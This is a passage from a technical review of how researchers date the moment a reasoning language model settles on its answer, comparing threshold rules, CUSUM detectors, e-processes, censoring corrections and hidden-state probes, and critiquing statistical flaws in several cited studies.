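| Entropy | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Four rules correctly applied to the same readings give four different steps. The first low reading comes at step 2, the largest single fall is at step 5, and readings stay low to the end only from step 8. A live detector, described below, raises its alarm at step 9.

| Rule | Works live? | Typical error |
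|---|---|---|
| First crossing of a threshold | Yes | Too early, because every reading is another chance to cross |
| Crossing that persists to the end | No | Too late, because one stray reading resets the date |
| Largest jump | No | Always gives a date, even if nothing changed |
| Best split into "before" and "after" | No | Assumes that there was exactly one change |
| Accumulated evidence (CUSUM, e-processes) | Yes | Fires some time after the change |

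The γ rule for yes/no questions is a weaker version of persistence, since it only requires the leading answer to stay the same after the commitment step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses the first two rules under different names. An answer is "available" once a forced answer is correct, and the model is "committed" once the forced answer stays correct at every later cut.

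### Why a first crossing comes too early

*The Detection-Extraction Gap* dates commitment to the first of nine cuts at which at least six of eight free continuations are correct. Suppose a chain's recoverability is 0.6 throughout, so that nothing changes and the true value never reaches the 0.75 threshold. The chance of six or more correct continuations at any one cut is

28 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6⁷ × 0.4 + 0.6⁸ = 0.315

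Each cut uses fresh samples, so the sampling errors are independent. If a chain has no early commitment and each cut has a 31.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the nine cuts passes is 1 − 0.685⁹, or about 97%. More than half of such chains pass by the second cut, so the rule would usually detect an early commitment where there was none.

With so few samples, a stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. Even requiring all eight continuations to be correct would let 14% of these chains pass somewhere. Requiring six of eight at two cuts in a row reduces the false-positive rate from 97% to 50%. Drawing 50 continuations per cut instead, with the same 75% threshold, reduces it to 11%.

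Wang and Zhu put the reliability of eight samples much higher than their own formula allows. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of N samples misses the true value by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

For eight samples and an error of 0.25, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ e, or 0.74. The inequality guarantees only a 26% chance that the estimate is within 0.25 of the true value, whereas the paper gives 91%. A guarantee of 91% would take 25 samples. Hoeffding's inequality understates this probability, though, and an exact binomial calculation gives 84% when recoverability is 0.6 and at least 82% for any recoverability.

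The error matters more in the corollary that, whenever the rule fires, the true recoverability is at least 0.5 with probability at least 91%. The inequality applies to a cut chosen in advance, not to one selected because its estimate was high. A chain with a constant recoverability of 0.45 passes at any given cut only 9% of the time, but at one or more of nine cuts 57% of the time.

Requiring persistence makes early dates less common but produces some late ones. Suppose recoverability does change, from 0.6 to 0.9 at the 50% cut, and the researcher again draws eight samples and requires six.

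| Rule | Dated too early | Dated to the 50% cut | Too late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Crossing that persists to the last cut | 26% | 56% | 18% |

More samples would improve both rows, but even a perfect estimate of recoverability could cross a threshold and fall back. Zhou and colleagues point out that the probability of ending correct is a martingale, meaning the best forecast of its next value is its current value. The same holds for the probability of ending in any fixed answer. Suppose 100 chains each have a 60% chance of ending in B, and their recoverability moves in small steps. The 60 chains expected to end in B must all pass 0.75 on the way to 1. Only three in four chains that reach 0.75 end in B, so 80 chains must reach it, and 20 of those end in another answer.

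If a researcher tracks each chain's own final answer, those 20 reversals never count as failures of B, because the target for those chains is the other answer. Choosing the target by outcome also makes the average curve rise, since every curve must end at 1. A rising average is therefore not evidence that the model was moving steadily towards its answer.

Unsteady curves seem to be a warning sign in practice. Among 2,912 cases that reached Wang and Zhu's threshold, 63 were problems on which all four of the model's full chains had been wrong. In those 63 cases, recoverability started at 0.33 on average, with an average of 3.2 drops between neighbouring cuts and a peak 44% of the way through. In the other cases, it started at 0.85, with 1.3 drops and a peak at 22%. Requiring at least half of the continuations to be correct at the first cut removed 74% of the 63 cases and only 11% of the others.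 That filter suits early stopping but is a poor choice for a study of timing, because it also removes chains that really commit late.

### How large a jump has to be

The largest jump is chosen without a threshold, so researchers need to compare it with what noise would produce. If recoverability stays at 0.6 and a researcher draws eight samples at each of nine cuts, the largest rise between neighbouring cuts averages roughly 0.35, so a jump of that size is not evidence of a real change. Merrill and Srivastava's rule for deceptive commitment is much safer. They drew 50 continuations per sentence and required a rise of 30 percentage points, which is at least three standard deviations of the sampling error at that sample size.

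The commitment boundary, the sentence at which step confidence rises most, doesn't have sampling error of this kind because the confidence comes directly from the model's probabilities. Confidence can still fluctuate from sentence to sentence without any commitment. In a trace with 40 sentences and normally distributed fluctuations, the largest rise would be about 1.2 times the second largest. The much larger reported ratio, about 4.6, is reasonable evidence of an abrupt change. A stronger test would run the same rule on simulated traces in which confidence fluctuates as much as in the real ones but rises gradually.

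### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

Change-point detection starts from a model of how readings behave before and after a change. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) forced an answer every 128 tokens and averaged the entropy of the answer's tokens. They assume that these entropies come from a distribution f₀ (the "uncertainty region") before an unknown step ν, and from f₁ (the "confidence region") from ν onward. They estimated both distributions from 100 reasoning traces on a mix of mathematics, coding, science and logic problems.

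Each new entropy H gets a score, called the log-likelihood ratio:

Z = log [ f₁(H) ÷ f₀(H) ]

The score is positive if the reading is more typical of the confidence region and negative if it is more typical of the uncertainty region. The detector, called CUSUM for "cumulative sum", adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

S at this step = max(0, S at the previous step + Z)

The detector raises an alarm when the running total S reaches a threshold h. S cannot fall below zero, because a long uncertain stretch would otherwise make it strongly negative and delay the alarm after a change.

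To apply this to the run at the start of the section, suppose readings are low 20% of the time before the change and 80% after it. A low reading then scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39, and a high one scores −1.39. Let h be 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | high | low | high | high | low | low | high | low | low | low |
| S | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

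The low reading at step 2 has no lasting effect, because the next reading cancels it. The high reading at step 7 delays the alarm by two steps but doesn't return the sum to zero. The alarm comes at step 9, which is when an observer could have known about the change. The best estimate of when the change happened is step 5, when the sum last left zero.

A higher threshold h gives fewer false alarms but longer delays. If the readings are independent within each regime, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^h steps, or about 55 for h = 4. The delay after a real change is roughly h divided by the average score in the confidence region, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(f₁, f₀). This is 0.83 in the example, so the expected delay is about five steps. Doubling h doubles the delay but squares the lower bound on the average wait for a false alarm, which is why accumulating evidence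 works much better than reacting to single readings.

The thresholds in the study are far higher than this theory requires:

| Model | h | KL(f₁, f₀) | Expected delay in steps | Expected delay in tokens | Mean length on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35 | 0.87 | 40 | 5,100 | 14,556 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 125 | 1.31 | 95 | 12,200 | 22,613 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 | 1.02 | 64 | 8,200 | 16,727 |

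For the first model, h = 9.2 should be enough to limit false alarms to one in 10,000 steps, with a delay of about 11 steps. Xu, He and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing which ones saved the most tokens without lowering accuracy. They explain the high values as a safety margin, since accuracy kept improving for about 20 steps after the change. The delays are a third to a half of a typical trace, so the alarm is useful for deciding when to stop but gives little information about when the model committed to an answer.

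### Steps that repeat the same evidence

Another likely reason for the high thresholds is that neighbouring readings are not independent. If a model stays on a wrong candidate for 1,280 tokens, ten forced answers in a row may have low entropy because of that one candidate. CUSUM counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence. In the worked example they would add 13.9 to the sum, more than three times the threshold. The paper cites a result that detectors of this type can still find a change when readings depend on one another, but that result doesn't make the false-alarm formula valid for such readings, and a live rule relies on that formula.

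The assumption of a single change also fails for most traces. In 36% of the 7-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME 2025, every score after the first positive one was positive. Another 63% returned to the uncertainty region at least once, and 1% never left it.

On the traces that went back and forth, DEER, which stops the first time the model's confidence in an answer crosses a threshold, lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 41.0%. CUSUM lowered it only to 54.1%. The exact figures warrant caution because the three groups together imply an overall accuracy of about 62% without early stopping, while the paper's main results give 41% for the same model and benchmark.

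Over three models and three benchmarks, CUSUM averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for full traces and 59.8% for DEER. The paper's headline token saving of 11.1% is for Qwen3-14B alone, and the average token counts for all three models imply about 10%. The confidence region also includes cases where the model is confident in a wrong answer. Traces that settled on a wrong answer averaged 19,210 tokens, and stopping them at the alarm saved 20% of those tokens without changing the outcome. In about 4% of the traces that settled on the right answer, the alarm came when the model's current answer was wrong.

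### Where the change falls, and how abrupt it is

In the same study, the change came 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones, depending on the model. Earlier changes were associated with correct answers, most strongly in the 7-billion-parameter model (a correlation of −0.45) and most weakly in Qwen3-14B (−0.26). Difficulty probably explains part of this, since models tend to settle later on hard problems and get more of them wrong.

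Xu, He and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts abruptly from exploration to convergence. Their main evidence is an average curve that drops steeply, but before averaging they aligned the traces at each one's largest drop in entropy, which produces a steep drop even when the traces are gradual.

Suppose entropy falls by an average of 0.05 per step over 20 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step. Every step has the same distribution, but the largest fall in a typical trace is about 0.24. If we align the traces at their largest falls and average them, the other fluctuations cancel out. The average curve then drops by about 0.24 at the centre and about 0.04 at every other step, which looks like a sudden transition.

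Averaging without alignment has the opposite effect, because abrupt changes at different times blur into a slope. A researcher could avoid both problems by sampling two sets of answers at each step, using one set to locate the steepest fall, and averaging the other around that point. Random sampling errors in the second set wouldn't line up, so a steep drop that remained would have to come from the traces themselves. Fluctuations shared by both sets would still line up, so a comparison with simulated gradual traces would be useful here too.

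### Positions in tokens and positions in percent

A relative position such as 34% can be calculated only once the trace has ended, and it depends on how much the model writes after settling. If a model settles at token 2,000 and stops at token 4,000, it settled 50% of the way through. If it then checks its work for another 4,000 tokens, that figure falls to 25%, although the model settled at the same token. Percentages also don't show differences in trace length, as with Qwen3-32B's two reasoning modes. If hard problems have longer traces, the change comes even later in tokens on those problems than the percentages suggest.

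Absolute positions have a different weakness, since fewer traces reach the later ones. Zhou and colleagues split any change in the average from one budget to a later one into two parts. The first comes from changes in the answers of traces still running at the later budget, and the second comes from traces that finish in between and drop out of the average.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on MATH-500, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but those that finished were disproportionately correct, and their removal lowered the average by 16.8 points. A 7-billion-parameter model had the same pattern, with a gain of 20.0 points and a loss of 24.4. Someone who plotted only the average could conclude that models abandon correct answers late in their reasoning, when in these data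 the unfinished traces were mostly getting better. Following a fixed group of traces avoids this mistake.

### Live rules and their guarantees

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple live rule as a replacement for their retrospective one. The live rule stops at the first token where |δ| is at least 2 and the last three available values favour the same answer. On the three parity tasks, the answer it stopped on matched the final answer only 51–52% of the time, no better than chance. On the comparison task, where the preference changes less often, it matched 95% of the time.

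The rule did so badly on parity partly because it stopped almost immediately. In the basic condition, the answer onset came on average at token 43.1, and the rule fired 42.9 tokens before it. At the first token only one value is available, so there are no earlier values to compare it with when checking that recent values agree.

In the parser-clean replication, the researchers instead used training runs to choose the margin, the number of values that must agree and a minimum amount of progress. On held-out runs, the rules predicted the final answer 97–100% of the time on parity and 89% on comparison. On parity, the rules had to wait until at least 65–75% of the way through, which is practical only because the templates make the length predictable. Each test set had just 19 to 29 runs. In the basic parity condition, the live rule fired 6.6 tokens before the onset, while the retrospective lead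 was 3.5 tokens, so a rule can evidently predict the answer before the preference has settled by the stricter definition.

Rules tuned on one kind of problem may not work on another. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a rule that needs no tuning data. It works like a series of bets that a signal will rise above its own recent trend. The signal is usually the number of consecutive forced answers that agree, rescaled by length. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each paragraph of reasoning multiplies it:

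new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × evidence)

The evidence lies between −1 and 1, and the stake depends only on earlier paragraphs. If the signal has no tendency to rise, the bettor can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1 ÷ α is then at most α, however many times the observer checks. For α = 0.05, the model stops when the wealth reaches 20. This accounts for the repeated checks that make first crossings unreliable, but it delays stopping. Because the stake is at most one half, wealth can grow by no more than 50% per paragraph and needs at least eight paragraphs to reach 20.

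The guarantee limits only false alarms, which are stops made when the signal had no upward tendency. It doesn't limit how often the model stops on a wrong answer or one it would later change. In tests with three models on four mathematics benchmarks, using at most half of the tokens reduced accuracy from 72.6% to 56.7%. The best competing method, which used 50 validation traces, reached 54.5%. Lee and colleagues obtained their results by trying many values of α, up to 0.95, and at 0.95 the bound barely limits false alarms.

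A live rule also has to suit its purpose, and a threshold on recoverability alone isn't enough to decide when to stop. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correct if continued, but an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer in the first chain and lower it in the second.

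### Traces without a date

Some traces never meet a rule's conditions, and leaving them out makes commitment look earlier or more common than it is. The effect was small in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, where two of the 64 comparison runs never committed. Counting each as a lead of zero would lower the mean lead only from 31.1 to 30.1 tokens. The effect can be much larger when a token limit cuts traces off. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a limit of 4,096 tokens stopped 44% of chains, and a limit of 16,384 stopped 11%.

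Statisticians call a cut-off trace censored, because its commitment may lie beyond the last observation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a similar problem with survival analysis. It records when an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and counts agents that haven't done so by step 20 as censored. A Kaplan–Meier curve then estimates the share of agents that haven't yet made such a claim at each step. Whenever a claim occurs, the curve multiplies the current share by the fraction of remaining agents that didn't make one at that step. The area under the curve up to the time limit, called the restricted mean, is the average time before a claim within that limit.

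Suppose six of ten traces commit at tokens 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000, and the other four reach a 4,000-token limit without committing. The average over the six is 1,750 tokens. The restricted mean over all ten is 2,650, and half the traces have committed by token 2,500.

The method assumes that censoring is independent of the event time, given the variables in the model. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) describes the usual cause of failure, a hidden factor that affects both censoring and the event time. Problem difficulty could easily be such a factor, since a hard problem can both delay commitment and make a trace long enough to reach the limit. This matters most when traces have different limits. If all traces have the same limit, the curve is sound up to that point but doesn't show what would have happened later.

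A trace that finishes without meeting the rule is not censored, because it has no later tokens in which the model could commit. Researchers should report the share of such traces separately. Dates can also be censored at the start. In Wang and Zhu's data, 67–92% of problems already pass at the 10% cut, so their first crossings can be dated only to 10% or earlier.

### Uncertainty and resolution

Zhang and colleagues resampled whole runs because neighbouring tokens are not independent evidence. The basic parity condition has 4,137 scored tokens from 96 runs, or about 43 per run. If any two values from the same run had a correlation of 0.5, the tokens would carry only as much information as about 190 independent ones, and an interval that treated them all as independent would be nearly five times too narrow.

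When several traces come from the same problem, the researcher has to resample whole problems to estimate uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues generated eight chains for each of 367 problems and found that 3.4% of chains reached a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. Ten problems accounted for 40% of these cases. Treating all 2,936 chains as independent would give an interval of about 2.7–4.1%, while resampling problems gave 2.4–4.5%.

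These intervals describe an average over many traces, so the date for a single trace needs its own interval. A researcher could estimate it by resampling the continuations at each cut, reapplying the rule, and recording how much the date changes.

Choosing a layer after seeing the results adds another bias. If 36 layers were all useless and each were tested on 100 yes/no questions, the best would score about 61% by luck, assuming independent errors. Neighbouring layers usually make similar errors, which reduces the effect. The choice of layer also matters little when several do about equally well, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Taking the earliest date found at any layer would be much worse, because any of 36 curves could cross the threshold early by chance, instead of just one. Choosing the layer on some traces and dating the commitment on others avoids this bias.

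If a researcher takes a reading every w tokens, a lasting change will be detected up to w tokens late, and w ÷ 2 tokens late on average. In a 2,878-token chain, the average length for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, readings at 10% intervals detect the change about 144 tokens late on average. If the answer onset is measured to the exact token, the measured lead is too short by the same amount. Readings after each sentence are usually closer together, but sentences vary in length, so a lead of five sentences could be 50 tokens or 300.

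Closer cuts help only if each one still gets enough samples. With 72 continuations, one can test nine cuts with eight samples each or three cuts with 24 each. Nine cuts locate the crossing more precisely but produce far more false crossings. A binary search would need fewer continuations, starting in the middle of the chain and moving earlier or later depending on the result. But it works only if the curve crosses the threshold once, and most of the AIME 2025 traces in the entropy study went back and forth.

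### A commitment point for failed reasoning

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, use "commitment point" to mean something quite different from a settled answer. They try to use a model's uncertainty about each token it writes to predict whether it will get a question wrong. They measure uncertainty in five ways, including the entropy of the next-token probabilities and the gap between the two most likely tokens. A simple classifier takes the mean and maximum of each measure over the first T tokens, where T is 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048.

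If one of these windows predicts failure better than the full trace, the researchers call the best window the commitment point and the failures "committed". They take this to mean that the model has settled on a wrong path by then and later tokens add only noise. If prediction keeps improving up to the full trace, they call the failures "persistent uncertainty". For Gemma4-31B on coding problems, the score for detecting failures was 0.430 with the first 256 tokens and 0.374 with the full trace. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, no early window did better than the full trace.

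The commitment point is defined for each combination of model and benchmark, so it can't show when the model settled on an answer in any single trace. Of 23 such combinations (some split by difficulty), 14 counted as committed and nine as persistent. In most of the 14, the 95% interval for the early window's advantage includes zero.

The paper's strongest statistical claim is circular. The paper reports that the early window did better in all 14 committed cases, which would happen by chance only six times in 100,000. But a case counts as committed only if its best early window beats the full trace, so the early window had to do better in all 14. The best of six noisy windows will often beat the full trace by luck. The pooled advantage of 0.013 has the same problem, because it covers only the 14 selected cases. A fair test would choose the window using half of the questions and measure its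 advantage on the other half.

Even a real advantage wouldn't show that the model had settled on an answer. Uncertainty in the first 256 tokens may just mean that the question is hard, and averaging over thousands of later tokens would dilute that signal whether or not the model had chosen a line of reasoning. To connect the two meanings of commitment, a researcher could force the model to answer at the same token counts and check whether it already gives its eventual wrong answer.

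## Signals that can be mistaken for a decision

A language model that weighs several options in writing has to name them. If it is about to write "C can't be right, because the dates don't fit", the hidden state just before "C" must contain the information needed to produce that letter. A probe that reads C from this state may be detecting the next word, even if the model already favours B. Han and colleagues use the term "imminent mention" for the candidate the model is about to name, and designed a test to separate it from the final answer.

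Hidden states carry information about upcoming words. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) predicted later tokens of a 6-billion-parameter model's output from a single hidden state with over 48% accuracy at some layers. Xu and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model, and their top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead.

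Models often mention the answer they will eventually give, so a probe trained to predict the final answer could beat guessing just by tracking which options the text names. In one of Han's experiments, guessing the most recently mentioned option letter as the final answer beat guessing the most common letter by 17.5 percentage points.

### Two probes at the same token

Han and colleagues call the synthetic puzzles mentioned earlier DecisionDepth. Each puzzle lists its candidates in the same role and in random order, so the wording doesn't reveal the answer. The main test used the 353 correct chains in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate first. The researchers trained two small probes of the same design on the hidden states at the token just before that name. One probe predicted the candidate about to be named, and the other predicted the final answer.

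The two probes need different baselines. With K candidates, a blind guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The imminent mention is always a wrong candidate at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own baseline:

emission gap = [accuracy on next mention − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − average of 1/K]

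The table shows accuracies with baselines in brackets.

| Model and task | Positions | Next mention | Final answer | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BBH Logical Deduction | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

The last row is weaker evidence because some of its positions come after the model has named the final answer. Only 61 positions met the stricter condition, fewer than the researchers' own minimum.

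Even the small excess for the final answer on DecisionDepth may come from the probe detecting which candidate the model is about to name. That candidate is never the final answer here, so the probe could rule it out and guess among the rest. For Qwen3.5-4B, this would give 23.4%, slightly more than the 22.1% observed. On a larger set of 883 positions, Han and colleagues count the final answer as weakly readable at 23.2%, but ruling out the next candidate named would give 23.6%.

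The pattern appears from layer 20 of 32 onward, not only in the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token. In these layers, the probe identified the next mention more than 90% of the time, while its accuracy on the final answer stayed close to chance. Neither target was readable at layer 16.

The probe could identify the final answer only just before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was 18.2%, no better than chance, sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the mention and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

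This late rise could mean that the probe detects only the next word, or that the model has just finished working out the answer. Llama 3.1 8B does no better than chance on DecisionDepth when it has to answer without reasoning, so it probably hasn't reached an answer when it names the first wrong candidate. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can detect a candidate the model won't choose, but it doesn't show that the probe missed a hidden decision.

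### Planted answers

A probe might also fail to find the final answer because it is too insensitive. To check this, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the vector for the correct candidate to each hidden state at different strengths, then retrained the probe. These are its accuracies on DecisionDepth:

| Strength of planted signal | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.0% |
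| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.7% |

A signal at a tenth of full strength would have raised accuracy noticeably in both models. The weakest signal is harder to judge because Llama's accuracy was lower with it than without it. On BBH Logical Deduction, the probe missed even the one-tenth signal, so its failure to find the final answer there is only weak evidence that the answer was absent. Qwen3.5-4B can answer 58% of those questions without any written reasoning.

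Planting a signal tests only whether the probe can detect that kind of signal. If the model represents its answer along a different direction, the probe could pass this test and still miss the answer.

The same limit applies to a test on MMLU prompts, in which Han and colleagues used a probe to look for the model's final answer before any reasoning. They first represented each option by its text, but the options were so similar in meaning that the probe couldn't recover a planted answer. They then gave each of the four option positions a fixed code, and the probe recovered planted codes every time at full strength and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of that strength. On the unaltered prompts it was right 26.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% for guessing and 27.6% for always choosing the most common position. This null result covers only one layer and one token of the prompt. Boppana and colleagues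 did read answers early, using larger models and different probes, and Han and colleagues don't think the two results contradict each other.

### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample, using rules they fixed before generating the data. They let Qwen3-8B reason at length about MMLU questions and used attention probes, which can draw on the whole prefix. They defined the next mention as the first option named in the following 64 tokens, and tested every position where the next mention differed from the final answer.

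On 467 new questions, both probes did better than guessing the most common letter, but the final-answer probe did so by a much larger margin. At layer 22, its margin was 62.8 points, which implies an accuracy of about 90%, while the next-mention probe's margin was 23.0 points. Layer 31 gave similar results.

Several checks suggest that the probe really tracked the model's answer:

- Before the model had named any option, the final-answer probe already beat its baseline by 40.2 points.
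- On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time.
- Repeating the last letter mentioned did far worse than the probe, so the probe wasn't just copying recent text.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret. The final answer stays the same throughout a chain, while the next mention keeps changing, so the next mention is harder to predict. Guessing the best single letter for each chain would predict its next mentions only 57.7% of the time. The next mention could also be dozens of tokens away, whereas on DecisionDepth it was always the next word. A hidden state need not contain a name that the model will write 50 tokens later.

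The two experiments differ in model, task, probe, token positions and reasoning mode, so they can't show which difference reverses the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out by testing two models on both tasks with the same method, but the next-mention probes didn't train reliably on DecisionDepth. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their training error. A probe's failure to train isn't evidence that the information is absent, so they computed no results for that task.

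Qwen3.5-4B, which had the large emission gap on DecisionDepth, also favoured the final answer on MMLU, by 35.6 points at layer 19. This result is exploratory because some of the probes had failed earlier training checks, but it suggests that the choice of model doesn't explain the reversal. The contrast between recall and multi-step tasks, described earlier, is a plausible cause.

The basic control for any probe that reads answers near candidates' names is to train a matching probe to predict which candidate is mentioned next, and to report both results. Testing only at positions where the answer and the next mention differ then shows which one the original probe follows. Shuffled-label baselines can also score above chance. In another of Han's experiments, a probe trained on shuffled next-mention labels still scored 42.6%, well above one in three, because the reasoning model tended to discuss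 options A to D in order. Han and colleagues excluded that experiment from their main evidence.

### Swapping one hidden state for another

Han and colleagues tested what the hidden state before a name controls by replacing it, at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, with a state from elsewhere in the same chain. The table shows which candidate the model named next.

| Replacement state | Named the new candidate | Named the original candidate |
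|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before a different candidate | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From another mention of the original candidate | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Random noise of matching size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap usually changed the next name to the candidate from the replacement state, so these states help determine which name comes next. But this result is largely expected, because the whole state just before a word has to carry the information for producing it.

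The final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped cases (about two chains), compared with 0.3% (about one chain) without a swap. This doesn't show that the final answer was already fixed, because the puzzle was still in the prompt, and a model that has named the wrong candidate once can still derive the right answer afterwards. Han and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory and didn't decide in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

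They had also tried a gentler intervention, pushing the hidden state in the direction that most shifted the probe's output toward another candidate. As a check, they first applied it where the model states its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. They therefore drew no conclusions from its effects elsewhere.

### Progress through the text

Hidden states also contain information about how far the model has got in its reasoning. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes can partly recover a token's relative position in the reasoning from the hidden state alone, though less well in long traces. Adding information about the question didn't consistently help. Since models usually become more certain as they write, a probe that appears to detect certainty might only detect that the model is close to finishing.

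The confound is strongest in fixed templates, where the same line always comes just before the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested for it by training a small network to compress each hidden state into two sets of eight numbers. They trained one set to predict δ, the log-odds of yes against no, and the other to predict the position in the template. They then checked how well each set predicted the other's target.

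On the basic parity task, the preference numbers predicted δ with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the position numbers. The preference numbers' lead at predicting δ ranged from 0.17 to 0.42 across the parity tasks, while the position numbers led by 0.50 to 0.85 at predicting position. Shuffling the training labels removed the corresponding advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that progress alone can't explain their readout, but they don't claim to have completely separated preference from progress. With a correlation of 0.72, the position numbers still contained a lot of information about the preference.

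Being on the fourth line of a template can indicate that the model is probably certain, but not whether it favours yes or no. If both answers are about equally common, position alone can't predict the sign of δ. Position is a more serious confound for probes that detect certainty or the moment of commitment, whichever answer the model favours.

The natural control is a baseline that uses only position or length. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, 2026) used one when looking for the step that ruins an otherwise recoverable chain of reasoning. In reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, no single probe located that step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

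A stricter control compares hidden states at the same position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied single hidden states from a chain of thought into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. They then trained probes to predict from the copied state whether the model would answer correctly. Earlier states led to correct answers more often, so a probe could have done well just by estimating the state's position.

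To rule out token position as the explanation, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the outcomes among states at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate but removed any link between an outcome and its particular state. Probes trained on the shuffled outcomes had an average AUROC of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.53 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for probes trained on the real outcomes. Position therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success. The same shuffle would work for testing a probe meant to detect commitment.

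### Preferences for letters and words

A model biased towards the letter B may appear to favour option B before it has processed the question. Any readout of option letters should therefore be more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, but Han's probe on MMLU prompts was not.

Moving the options around is a stronger control. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tests whether models can answer legal multiple-choice questions from the options alone, describes placing the correct option in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignores the content and picks the slots 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, its accuracy for the four placements will match those figures, which average 25%. An average above 25% must come from the content of the options.

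To find out when a model settled on an answer, a researcher could test whether an early preference for option B is for its content or its letter by reordering the options and generating new chains of thought. If the content of B is now at D, a preference for the content would move to D, while a preference for the letter would stay on B. The chains have to be new because the old text may refer to options by their original letters.

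Another remedy is to divide out the model's preference for each letter, as in the correction for answer words described earlier. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), this reduced letter bias, but reordering the options still changed the answers almost as often as before. The correction removes a constant preference, so it doesn't stabilize unstable answers.

Yes/no questions have the same problem. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, because its log-odds were so far towards yes that none crossed zero. The log-odds were still informative, because valid conclusions scored higher than invalid ones about 89% of the time.

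A rule based only on the sign of δ would assign a preference for yes to each of these questions, regardless of how the model judged it. Moving the threshold away from zero raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, even though the researchers chose the new threshold using other logical structures. It is therefore worth checking whether δ differs between questions before treating its sign as a decision.

### Probes that work out the answer

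A powerful probe may work out the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for one version of this problem, using parts of speech such as noun and verb. Its control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model's representations can't contain these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label.

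Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the representations because the network could memorise nearly anything.

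*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises these control tasks as unlike real language tasks, because the best possible solution to them is pure memorisation. For finding when a model commits to an answer, the more serious limit is that a probe that fails on random labels may still be able to work out the answer itself. The same limit applied to Boppana's random-label control.

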